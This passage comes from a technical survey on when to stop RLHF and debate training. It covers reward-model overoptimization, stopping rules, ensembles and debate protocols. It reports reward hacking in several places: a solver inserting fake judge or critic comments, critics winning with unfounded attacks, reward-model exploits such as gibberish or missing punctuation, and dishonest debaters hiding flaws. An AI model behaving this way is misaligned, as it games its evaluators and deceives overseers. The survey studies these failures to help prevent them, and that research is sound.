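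Policy size mattered less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although the larger one gained less from optimization. If this pattern holds more widely, developers could find the peak with a small policy before training a large one, but a comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence that it does.

### How the reward model affects the stopping point

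More preference data makes a reward model harder to exploit, so a policy can safely train for longer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much longer. In their simplified model, the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the average gain in quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

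Here $K$ is the KL limit, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, a higher limit cannot raise the maximum gain and only gives the policy more room to exploit errors. The limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of $M$, so ten times as many comparisons would justify raising it by about 2.3 nats.

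In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable quality closely followed the predicted $\sqrt{\log M}$, but $\log M$ fitted almost as well. The researchers tested best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers but did not train a policy, and they used the gold model to find each peak. Developers could use the formula to adjust a limit as their data grows, but they would still need to measure the first limit.

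A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how long a policy can train against it. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, with language models as judges. Training a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before its verdict raised its agreement with the gold model from 60.0% to 83.2% of story pairs. A policy trained against this improved judge reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained against the original judge was rated 542 at the same step, so the better judge gave better results only if training stopped in time.

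Judges that gave a verdict without reasoning were less accurate on the fixed test than judges that reasoned first, but they produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and the gold model gave verdicts without reasoning, so it may have favored policies trained by similar judges. A limited check with another judge was inconclusive. Raychev and colleagues also found that an intermediate checkpoint of a judge could train a better policy than a later, more accurate one. These results give developers a reason to compare judges by briefly training trial policies against them.

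### A stopping rule with a guarantee

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derived a rule that provably stops training before the true reward falls. The rule applies to worlds with a finite number of states and actions, such as a maze. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure $\eta$, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state.

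All the possible lists form a polytope, a solid with flat faces in many dimensions. A reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and training moves the policy in whichever available direction raises the proxy reward fastest. If the proxy and true rewards are less than 90° apart, training that starts inside the solid raises both at first. When the policy reaches a face, it can't go straight on, so it moves along the face, in a direction that may lower the true reward. Each further face turns the path farther from the proxy's direction, so the risk of lowering the true reward grows as training continues.

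Suppose that the policy is now moving at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy's direction, and that the true reward's direction is at most $\theta$ from the proxy's. In the worst case, the policy's movement and the true reward are $\varphi+\theta$ apart, and the true reward falls if that sum exceeds 90°. Training is therefore safe as long as $\cos\varphi\ge\sin\theta$. Developers can calculate $\cos\varphi$ from how much proxy reward the policy gains per unit of movement. The rule is to stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

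$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1})-J(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert}<\sin(\theta)\,\lVert R\rVert,$$

where $J$ is the expected proxy reward and $\lVert R\rVert$ is the length of the proxy reward vector, counting only directions in which policies can differ. If $\theta$ is 30°, training stops when the proxy reward rises at less than half the maximum possible rate. This is a plateau rule whose threshold depends on how wrong the proxy might be.

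Karwowski and colleagues tested a rule that stops optimization as soon as any reward within $\theta$ of the proxy might fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. They tried 30,400 combinations of small worlds, rewards and settings. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them without the rule and in none with it. However, the policies trained with the rule lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the kind of world. The losses were smaller when $\theta$ was small.

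The guarantee also requires a correct upper bound on $\theta$. The researchers built both rewards and could calculate the angle, whereas a chatbot developer would have to estimate it from expert ratings or the amount of preference data. If the estimate is too high, training stops earlier than necessary, and if it is too low, the outcome can be as bad as with no stopping rule. For a language model, every partial text is a separate state, so developers could only approximate the occupancy measure from samples, which would take a lot of computation. The rule makes most sense where a fall in true reward would be much worse than a missed gain.

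### Practical rules and how they fail

Developers of language models mostly rely on simpler rules, none of which comes with such a guarantee.

| Stop when | What developers need | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence reaches a limit | A peak measured with the same training method | Extremely overrated answers can fit within the limit |
| The reward reaches a threshold or levels off | Only the proxy's scores | The score keeps rising after quality has peaked |
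| An ensemble of reward models disagrees | Several models with different errors | All the models overrate the same answers |
| Fresh human ratings fall | People to rate current answers | Ratings are expensive and noisy, and answers can fool raters |

Many developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward instead of setting a hard limit. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like early stopping. Quality depended on the KL divergence the policy reached, regardless of the penalty's strength. They cautioned that this could change with other training settings.

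A KL limit prevents severe exploitation of the reward model only if that exploitation requires a large change in the policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a large change isn't needed when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme scores are rare but much less rare than under an exponential distribution. If errors in the reward model cause the heavy tail, a policy can reach any average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence while its answers are no better than before.

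Suppose that the original policy produces answers overrated by at least $x$ points with probability $1/x^2$, and that training raises this probability to $10/x$. The average proxy reward rises by about 10 points or more, whatever $x$ is. If $x$ is 1,000, the trained policy gives such answers 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the original policy is about 0.08 nats. If $x$ is a million, the divergence is about 0.00015 nats. No useful KL limit would rule out such a policy. If the original probability were $e^{-x}$ instead, giving answers overrated by 1,000 points 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

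A reward threshold has the same weakness. Suppose developers accept only answers that score above a threshold. If the reward's errors are independent of quality and heavy-tailed enough, raising the threshold eventually selects only for error, and the average quality of accepted answers returns to that of the original policy. If the errors are independent of quality and light-tailed enough, raising the threshold keeps selecting better answers.

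Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for highly overrated text. A policy that produced the best result 1% of the time would have needed over 13 nats of KL divergence to raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Heavy tails are therefore probably not the usual cause of overoptimization, but results from two models are weak evidence about newer ones. The theorems that make light tails reassuring also assume that errors are independent of quality, which the researchers doubt. Capping the reward removes the heavy tail but does not correct ordinary errors.

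Waiting for the proxy reward to level off usually means stopping late. In a simple mathematical example in *Critical-State RL* (2026), the proxy reward is $1-e^{-x}$ after an amount of training $x$, and the true reward is the proxy reward minus a hidden penalty of $0.15x$. The true reward peaks at about step 10. Over 400 simulated runs with noisy measurements, a stopping rule applied to the true reward stopped at step 9.2 on average, and the same rule applied to the proxy stopped at step 19.0. The delay lowered the true reward only from 0.560 to 0.547, since the curve is flat near its peak. A run that continued to step 60 ended at 0.449.

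### Ensembles and fresh labels

Different reward models may make different mistakes, so disagreement between them can be a warning. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models that differed only in random seed, on preference data in which a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. They used the ensemble to change the reward, either by taking the lowest of the five scores or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement.

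Coste and colleagues found that two cautious ways of combining scores from five reward models prevented overoptimization in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples. Averaging the scores did not, because one badly mistaken model can still raise the average. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, while a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which held back quality. An ensemble can therefore permit longer training, but they tested only a limited amount of optimization.

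Ensembles can't detect an error that all their members share. If five models each overrate padded answers by two points, their scores agree and the policy learns to pad. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found several kinds of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) that survived for this reason. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but did not eliminate reward hacking. Two later analyses, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), show mathematically that averaging removes independent errors but leaves shared ones for the policy to exploit.

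Fresh human ratings measure the policy's current answers directly, but they are noisy. Coste and colleagues note that annotators typically agree with one another only 60% to 75% of the time. To detect a fall in the policy's win rate from 60% to 55% with reasonable confidence, developers would need nearly 800 comparisons at each checkpoint. People can also prefer an answer that only appears correct, in which case their ratings rise along with the learned reward.

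Developers can check more often when they have an independent automatic evaluation. *EvalStop* (2026) proposes ending a run after the evaluation score drops a set number of times in a row and keeping the best checkpoint. In tests where 80% of jobs used RLHF, the rule caught 99% of the runs with reward hacking, and 98% of the runs it stopped had reward hacking. A rule based on a plateau in the training loss caught only 38%, and one that stopped every job at a fixed point had a false-positive rate of 65%. These results depend on an evaluation that tracks true quality, which a second reward model with the same flaws as the first would not do.

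### Retraining the reward model

Fresh labels can also improve the reward model. In iterated RLHF, developers collect comparisons of the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and then train the policy again. Gao and colleagues predicted the benefit of splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k)$$

With $a=1$, $b=0.4$ and $d=4.5$, the second round adds about 1.2 to the gold score, the third 0.7 and the fourth 0.5. The formula assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay constant across rounds and that each round continues from the policy the previous one produced.

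Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small language models and a gold model in place of human raters. Quality improved in each round, but for most methods the gains were small after the third. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size.

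Restarting the policy from its original version in each round was most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round often began the new one already overoptimized, and some never recovered even though the reward model had improved. Each round ran for 6,000 steps, long enough to pass the peak, so the experiment does not show whether continuing would work better with shorter rounds. Wolf and colleagues conclude that early stopping matters most when the policy carries over from one round to the next.

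Iterated RLHF relies on the policy to find exploits by accident. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a separate attacker to look for them. The attacker was rewarded for answers that scored above a typical answer on the target reward model but very low on a second reward model. The researchers paired about 1,000 of these answers with ordinary ones, labeled the ordinary answers as better and retrained the target from scratch.

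The attacker found a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. Human raters confirmed that 79% to 100% of the attacks worked, depending on the model. For one model, the humans confirmed 83% of the attacks, but Llama 405B, a language model used as a judge, confirmed only 24%. Developers who relied on that judge would have missed most of the successful attacks on that model.

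Bukharin and colleagues stopped adversarial training after two rounds, when the attacker no longer succeeded. Policies could then train for two to three times as many steps before quality declined. The process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. In the tests with a gold model, peak quality during training improved only slightly, so the main benefit was a wider margin for error in deciding when to stop training the policy.

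An attacker's failure to find exploits is weak evidence that none remain, as the stalled attackers in Go showed. This attacker also couldn't find answers that both reward models overrated, because it earned reward only when they disagreed. Adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the final policy worse, which the researchers attribute to the attacks' lack of variety. The two studies suggest that two or three rounds of one error-finding method bring most of its benefit, so developers who want to go further should probably change the method.

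Other work supports the general approach. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that policies trained against hardened reward models had lower KL divergence and that a language-model judge preferred their answers. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) keeps the reward model frozen and trains an auditor on an attacker's exploits. During RLHF, the auditor reduces the reward for answers that look like exploits.

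### Detecting reward hacking without true labels

Without a gold model or an answer key, developers can look for signs that the policy has begun producing unusual answers. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduces a reward model whose internal representation keeps mainly the information relevant to human preferences. In tests on four language models and 15 datasets, reward-hacked answers were far from the policy's answers from before RLHF in this representation.

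Miao and colleagues measure how far an answer lies from the original answers using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the original answers vary in each direction. If the original answers follow a normal distribution, developers can calculate how often one would lie at least that far away by chance. Miao and colleagues flag an answer if this probability is below 1% and track the share of flagged answers during training. About 1% of ordinary answers would be flagged by chance, so the warning sign is a sustained rise above that level.

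The method needs no true labels during training, but when the researchers tested it, they used GPT-4 to decide which answers counted as reward hacking. Because it detects unusual answers rather than bad ones, it could set off the alarm when a policy has learned a better style, or miss an exploit that resembles ordinary answers. When the alarm goes off, developers can pause and collect human ratings, which would take far fewer labels than rating every checkpoint.

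Disagreement between reward models can serve as a similar warning. Bukharin and colleagues found almost no correlation between disagreement and quality among ordinary answers (−0.05) but a strong negative correlation among the attacker's answers (−0.70). Small changes in disagreement are therefore mostly noise, and developers should react only when it becomes unusually high.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, try to predict the onset of reward hacking before training begins. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts exploit a loophole, such as a flaw in the tests that check its code. Their simulator models how each kind of behavior spreads during training. They fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then simulated eight training plans for a 4-billion-parameter model many times each to predict the median onset. The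 typical error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of each plan.

The order of the training problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem all affected when hacking took over. How often a model hacked before training did not determine the onset, and repeated runs of the same plan had different onsets. A step limit copied from an earlier run is therefore risky. Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose a better order for the same problems, which let training continue 96.6% longer before the onset.

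By the time half of all attempts are hacks, training has already gone too far for most purposes. The simulator also estimates the step by which a fifth of runs would reach the onset, which gives a more cautious limit. But a developer who wanted to stop at a hacking rate of 5% would need to test the simulator's accuracy at that rate. The simulator also needs a detector that can label the hacks in the small runs, so it can't predict the onset of exploits that nobody has learned to recognize. This is a particular problem on tasks without an answer key. Kenton and colleagues could tell that their policy was persuading the judge to accept wrong solutions because they could check its final answers, but developers often have no correct answers to check against.

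## How long debates and debate training should run

Debate, in which a critic attacks a solver's answer before a judge votes on it, is one way to make a judge harder to exploit. Developers choose how many turns the debaters get before the verdict and how many steps to train them for. An extra turn may give the judge a decisive fact, or give a dishonest debater another chance to mislead. Further training may improve the answers, or only make the debaters better at fooling the judge.

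### What extra turns add in theory

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates debate with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which the judge prefers because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement after the first changes who is ahead, so the verdict depends on when the debate stops.

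Under this rule, a debate ends at a preset limit or when one debater resigns because it no longer expects to change the judge's mind. It does not end when the judge feels sure, because a judge may feel sure about a trip to Bali before thinking about passports.

To work out what each turn adds, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast computer program, $H$, and assumed that both debaters argue perfectly. Here $q$ is the question, and $x$ and $y$ are the debaters' statements.

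| Turns | What the judge can settle | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Questions it can answer alone | $H(q)$ |
| 1 | Questions whose answers it can check | $\exists x\, H(q,x)$ |
| 2 | Questions where it can check a reply to the answer | $\exists x\,\forall y\, H(q,x,y)$ |
| A number that grows with the question | Any problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes | $\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,\ldots)$ |

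The two-turn formula means that Alice can make some statement $x$ that convinces the judge whatever reply $y$ Bob gives.

Debates can stay short because they follow only one line of argument. Suppose Alice states how many of the first 1,048,576 whole numbers are prime. Bob thinks the total is wrong, so Alice gives a count for each half of the range and Bob picks the half with the error. They repeat this until, after 20 halvings, one number remains and the judge checks whether it is prime.

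Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed. The programs took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that could see nothing else. One program always argued for the true label.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player wins, liar can change its claim | Honest player wins, liar must commit to one label |
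|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Adding two turns to the debate helped, but making the lying debater commit to its claims in advance helped more. Developers who think their debates are too short could therefore first check whether debaters can change their claims partway through.

Some questions need more turns than the limit allows. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge reward a debater who successfully argues that the question cannot be settled in time, though the opponent can win by settling it. They warn that debate would be useless if the best strategy were always to plead ignorance.

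A debate can be long without taking much of the judge's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that any problem debate can decide has a debate protocol in which the judge makes only about $\log n$ queries, where $n$ is the size of the problem. Increasing $n$ from a thousand to a million would only double the number of queries. The result concerns ideal debaters, so developers can't use it to work out how many turns a chatbot needs.

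### When neither debater can find the flaw

The halving method requires Bob to know which half contains the error. A dishonest debater can break a claim into parts so that the error is impossible to locate, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a very large number that is the product of two primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number is not prime, but finding its factors would take far too much computation. Alice claims that it is prime, splits the possible factors into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one range does contain a factor but can't tell which.

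Extra turns make this worse. If each claim splits into ten and the debate goes down three levels, there are 1,000 final claims. If one of them is false and Bob has to guess, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. Otherwise, the judge checks a true claim and Alice wins.

One response is to stop splitting claims. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates with a set number of rounds and a verdict only at the end. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain, this lets an honest debater with limited computing power win, but the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form people could check. For a large program, that would mean documenting how every part works.

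Prover-estimator debate keeps the splitting but changes Bob's job:

1. The prover, Alice, splits the claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each one is true.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until it is small enough for a person to judge.

Alice earns reward by correctly identifying errors in Bob's probabilities. If one of ten claims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice can't find a probability that is far off, so she earns almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

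The drawback is that Bob can also defeat some valid arguments by expressing a little doubt about every part. The guarantee for an honest prover therefore requires a stable argument, meaning that if every smaller claim has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a $\rho\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong, for some constant $\rho$. For example, if two-thirds of studies support a drug, the conclusion that most of them do has $\rho=4$.

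Under these conditions, an honest prover can expect a reward of at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}},$$

where $d$ is the number of levels. With $\rho=4$, that is 1/64 for two levels and 1/4,096 for five. The estimator must keep its own errors smaller than this, and the computation that the proof allows it for doing so grows by a factor of more than $\rho^2$ with each level, or more than 16 here. Depth is therefore expensive even when the argument is sound.

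The theory also provides a way to test whether training has worked without an answer key. If the estimator is strong enough, the prover's average reward can't exceed its share of correct answers times $1/\rho^{d+1}$, plus a small error $\eta$. For example, if $\rho=2$, $d=2$, $\eta=0.005$ and the average reward is 0.11, the prover must be right at least $(0.11-0.005)\times 8=84\%$ of the time. With a weak estimator, the prover could earn the same reward with worse answers, so the test depends on training the estimator well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several estimator updates for each prover update.

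A 2026 revision corrected an error in their main theorem with a new definition of stability. Practical evidence is also discouraging so far. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe the first full attempt to train this kind of debate with reinforcement learning. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### Training debaters against a weaker judge

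*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) provided early evidence that training debaters can help a judge. Its debaters argued for answers the researchers assigned. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, let the solver choose its own answers and measured whether they improved.

They trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both solver and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the validation problems, which resembled difficult high-school mathematics competition problems. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

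In the one-turn version, the judge saw only the solution. The two-turn version added the critic's attack on it, and the three-turn version added the solver's reply. The judge voted eight times on each debate, and the solver's reward was its share of the votes. Neither the judge nor the opponent could see a player's private reasoning.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
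| Judge sees the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge sees the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Reward comes from the answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the one-turn method and training on true answers. The first figure combines three runs, the second combines four runs with different instructions or length limits for the critic, and the third comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has a higher peak than the one-turn method, but acknowledge this is overconfident because their calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

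The difference in the judge's reliability was more striking. The researchers measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if the judge's verdicts always match the truth and 0 if they are unrelated to it. A useless judge can still have high accuracy. If 75% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 75% of the time but gives the solver no reason to improve.

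Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily. The solver learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and the solver did not develop the same tricks, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

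### Why a plateau matters more than a peak

The 72.6% in the table is the highest accuracy the one-turn method reached, and the researchers needed the answer key to find that peak. Developers without an answer key would see only the rising reward and could easily train past it.

Suppose one method reaches 75% accuracy a fifth of the way through training, then falls steadily to 55%. Another reaches 73% at the same point and stays there. A developer who stops at a random moment after that point gets 65% on average from the first method and 73% from the second. The second method is therefore the better choice unless the developer can find the first method's peak.

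Kenton and colleagues argue in favor of debate on the grounds that its accuracy held up for many steps after its peak. A plateau makes stopping late much less harmful, though a stopping rule is still needed.

Tests against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training showed that the solver kept improving until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%. Accuracy on validation problems also leveled off around the 40% point, and there was no clear sign of cycling. But the opponents were only 5% of the training run apart, so the tests could have missed a slower cycle.

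Irving and colleagues foresaw, among other dangers, that two honest debaters might get so little practice at exposing lies that they forget how, and lying would then start to win debates again. Developers who continue training well after performance plateaus should therefore occasionally test the critic on old dishonest solutions.

The 40% figure is specific to this experiment. Debate reached its peak more slowly than the one-turn method, partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for stability and used only about half of each batch to train the solver. With a fifth of the problems, one-turn training went through the same stages faster and exploited the judge sooner, so a step limit from one dataset may be too high for a smaller one.

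A critic may stop improving even though it can tell right solutions from wrong ones better than its arguments show. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used true answers to train a critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned this reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy. In such a case, more training steps would probably help less than a better judge.

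### How long a critique should be

In Kenton and colleagues' first experiments, which had no word limit, the critic dominated the game by writing at length. They then limited critiques and replies, but not the solution, to 50, 100 or 150 words, and reduced a player's reward in proportion to any excess. Training went similarly under all three limits, and accuracy did not drop.

The limit did not make the critic honest. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of problems. At 150 words it became more aggressive, used bold text and sometimes dominated the debate.

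A short limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues consider this a serious drawback, but they think debate training will probably end with the judge being fooled unless the players are restricted in some way. Their experiments do not show how much a stronger judge could safely read. A developer could raise the limit gradually and go back to the previous one if the judge starts rejecting more correct solutions.

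### Why other experiments disagree

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with an experiment by Wells and colleagues, who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose in that experiment too, but the critic learned to win with harsh, unfounded criticism, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a four-turn version, the critic first approved the solution and then attacked it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

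Having the last word can't be the whole explanation, because the critic also spoke last in the two-turn debates that worked. The difficulty of the problems may matter more. Wells and colleagues trained a model that could already solve most of its problems, even though they had limited the length of its reasoning. If a solver is right 95% of the time, a critic that wins only by exposing real errors wins 5% of debates. Nearly all the reward it could still gain would come from making the judge reject correct solutions. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the solver was still wrong about a quarter of the time at its peak, so an honest critic could win more often.

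The other experiment also used less capable models and did not limit critiques to 50 to 150 words. No one has changed these features one at a time, so their relative importance is unclear.

Researchers also disagree about whether a reply to the critic is worth another turn. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate without training any of the models and compared it with consultancy, in which a model argues for its own answer and no critic responds. They scored the judge using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it recognizes correct and incorrect answers. They also reviewed how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict.

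| Debater and judge | Change in score from debate, in points | Judge checks, without a critic | Judge checks, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | +7.3 to +14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, logic | +14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, logic | +15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | +1.4, within chance | 67–82% | 16–31% |
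| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | −0.2, within chance | 61–67% | 25–53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarized the argument instead of checking it.

One critique is usually enough for a single evaluation, because almost all the benefit of debate came from the critic's first statement. Where debate helped, removing the later replies left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged and made no measurable difference to the score. Adding turns also did not help in the cases where debate gave no benefit.

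Elasky and colleagues caution that this result may not apply to training. Kenton and colleagues found that a third turn gave no advantage with their standard judge, but it did help when they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the solver quickly exploited this judge. A critique helped, and the solver's reply helped further. With all three turns, the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as the standard judge did with two.

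Judges can be weak in two ways. The judge in the Google DeepMind study could not work through the problem itself but could still benefit from hearing both sides. The weakest judges in the other study stopped checking once a critic spoke, and more argument can't fix that. In the three-turn debates, the extra turn improved the verdicts but not the debate itself, in which the critic invented quotations and the solver answered in capital letters.

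Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tried something between these two approaches. It sampled many solutions, critiques and replies and selected those the judge scored best for each player, without training the models. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them less accurate. Adding a critique reversed this, and a reply raised accuracy further. A reply also helped on visual puzzles but lowered accuracy on formal proofs, where giving the solver more time to think worked better than debate. The main experiments used only 28 questions, and the debaters had no private reasoning.

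Selecting the most effective critiques added almost nothing over using ordinary ones. That seems to conflict with preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which training against a frozen critic was no better than having no critic. The amount of optimization may explain the difference, since picking the best of ten or twenty solutions gives a solver far less opportunity to exploit a fixed critic than a long training run does. A developer can use selection to rule out poor debate formats with little compute, but it is not a reliable way to decide whether the critic needs to keep learning.

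### Human judges and who should end the debate

Early studies with people used questions about short stories. In the setup Julian Michael describes in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge has not. The debaters can show the judge verified quotations. According to Kenton and colleagues, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve people's accuracy, whereas later work with skilled human debaters did. The first debates may have been too short, but the debaters' skill is an equally plausible explanation.

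*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. In the main comparison, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve. The gain is substantial, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

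Debate helped AI judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. A debate length that works for human judges may therefore not suit the AI judge that replaces them in training.

When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts by weighted voting, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, a larger gain than a longer debate could be expected to produce. Developers who have more human time available may do better to add judges than debate turns.

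Letting judges stop as soon as they feel confident would save human time. Carro and colleagues found some support for this idea, since highly confident verdicts were more reliable, but they measured confidence after all three turns. A judge's confidence after one turn may be much less reliable, as the vacation example shows. Training under this rule would also give debaters a reason to make a strong first impression, so that the debate ends before the opponent can answer.

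A safer rule would let the judge ask for more turns but not cut the debate short. Each side would always get one chance to reply, and the debate would then end when both debaters passed, the judge asked for nothing more or the turns ran out. Developers would still need to check that judges ask for extra turns when needed. Letting AI judges ask questions between turns made no significant difference to accuracy in preliminary tests by Elasky and colleagues.

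### Choosing the number of turns and spotting a failing judge

Both choices require some problems with known answers, even if most training tasks have none. Developers should keep these problems out of training and use them only to measure the judge's accuracy.

1. Test the judge on solutions without any critique, then test how well the critic can classify the same solutions. If the critic is no better than the judge, replace one of them before adding turns.
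2. Start with a solution and one short critique. Read a sample of verdicts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims or only repeats them.
3. If the judge checks claims but can't solve the problems alone, run a short training trial with a reply from the solver. A test before training may miss the benefit, because the solver has not yet learned to exploit the judge.
4. Keep the third turn only if the judge's MCC or the solver's accuracy improves on the known problems. With a strong judge, two turns will often be enough.
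5. Train until solver and critic both stop improving against each other's earlier and later versions, then keep a checkpoint from the stretch in which the judge's MCC is stable.

As another check, Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after every statement. If the final statement still often reverses that opinion, the debate has not converged. If the late reversals on the known problems are mostly toward the truth, another turn may help. If they are mostly away from it, the last speaker is probably misleading the judge, and another turn would only give the other side the same opportunity.

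A judge can fail in two directions, and the remedies differ.

| What developers see | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts more wrong solutions while the solver's reward rises | The solver is exploiting the judge | Add a critique, or a reply if the judge is weak |
| The judge rejects more correct solutions and the critic wins almost every debate | The critic is exploiting the judge | Shorten critiques or use harder problems |
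| The judge stops checking when a critic speaks | The judge treats argument as evidence | Change its instructions or use a stronger judge |
| The judge's explanations become much shorter | Its checking may have become superficial | Compare its verdicts with known answers |

The last sign is weak on its own, because Google DeepMind's weakened judge wrote less over time in every version of the debate, including the one that worked best.

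These measurements need a large sample, because even with 400 labeled solutions at each of two checkpoints, a fall in the judge's accuracy from 80% to 75% could easily be chance. The labeled problems should also be as similar as possible to the real task. A judge that is still reliable on mathematics may already be failing on essays or research plans, where neither debater can point to a step that is plainly wrong.

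## When a clean red-team result is enough to stop

After training, developers must decide whether the defender is safe enough to release. They usually ask a red team of people or automated attackers to look for remaining weaknesses. If the red team finds none, the defender may be safe, or the search may have ended too soon.

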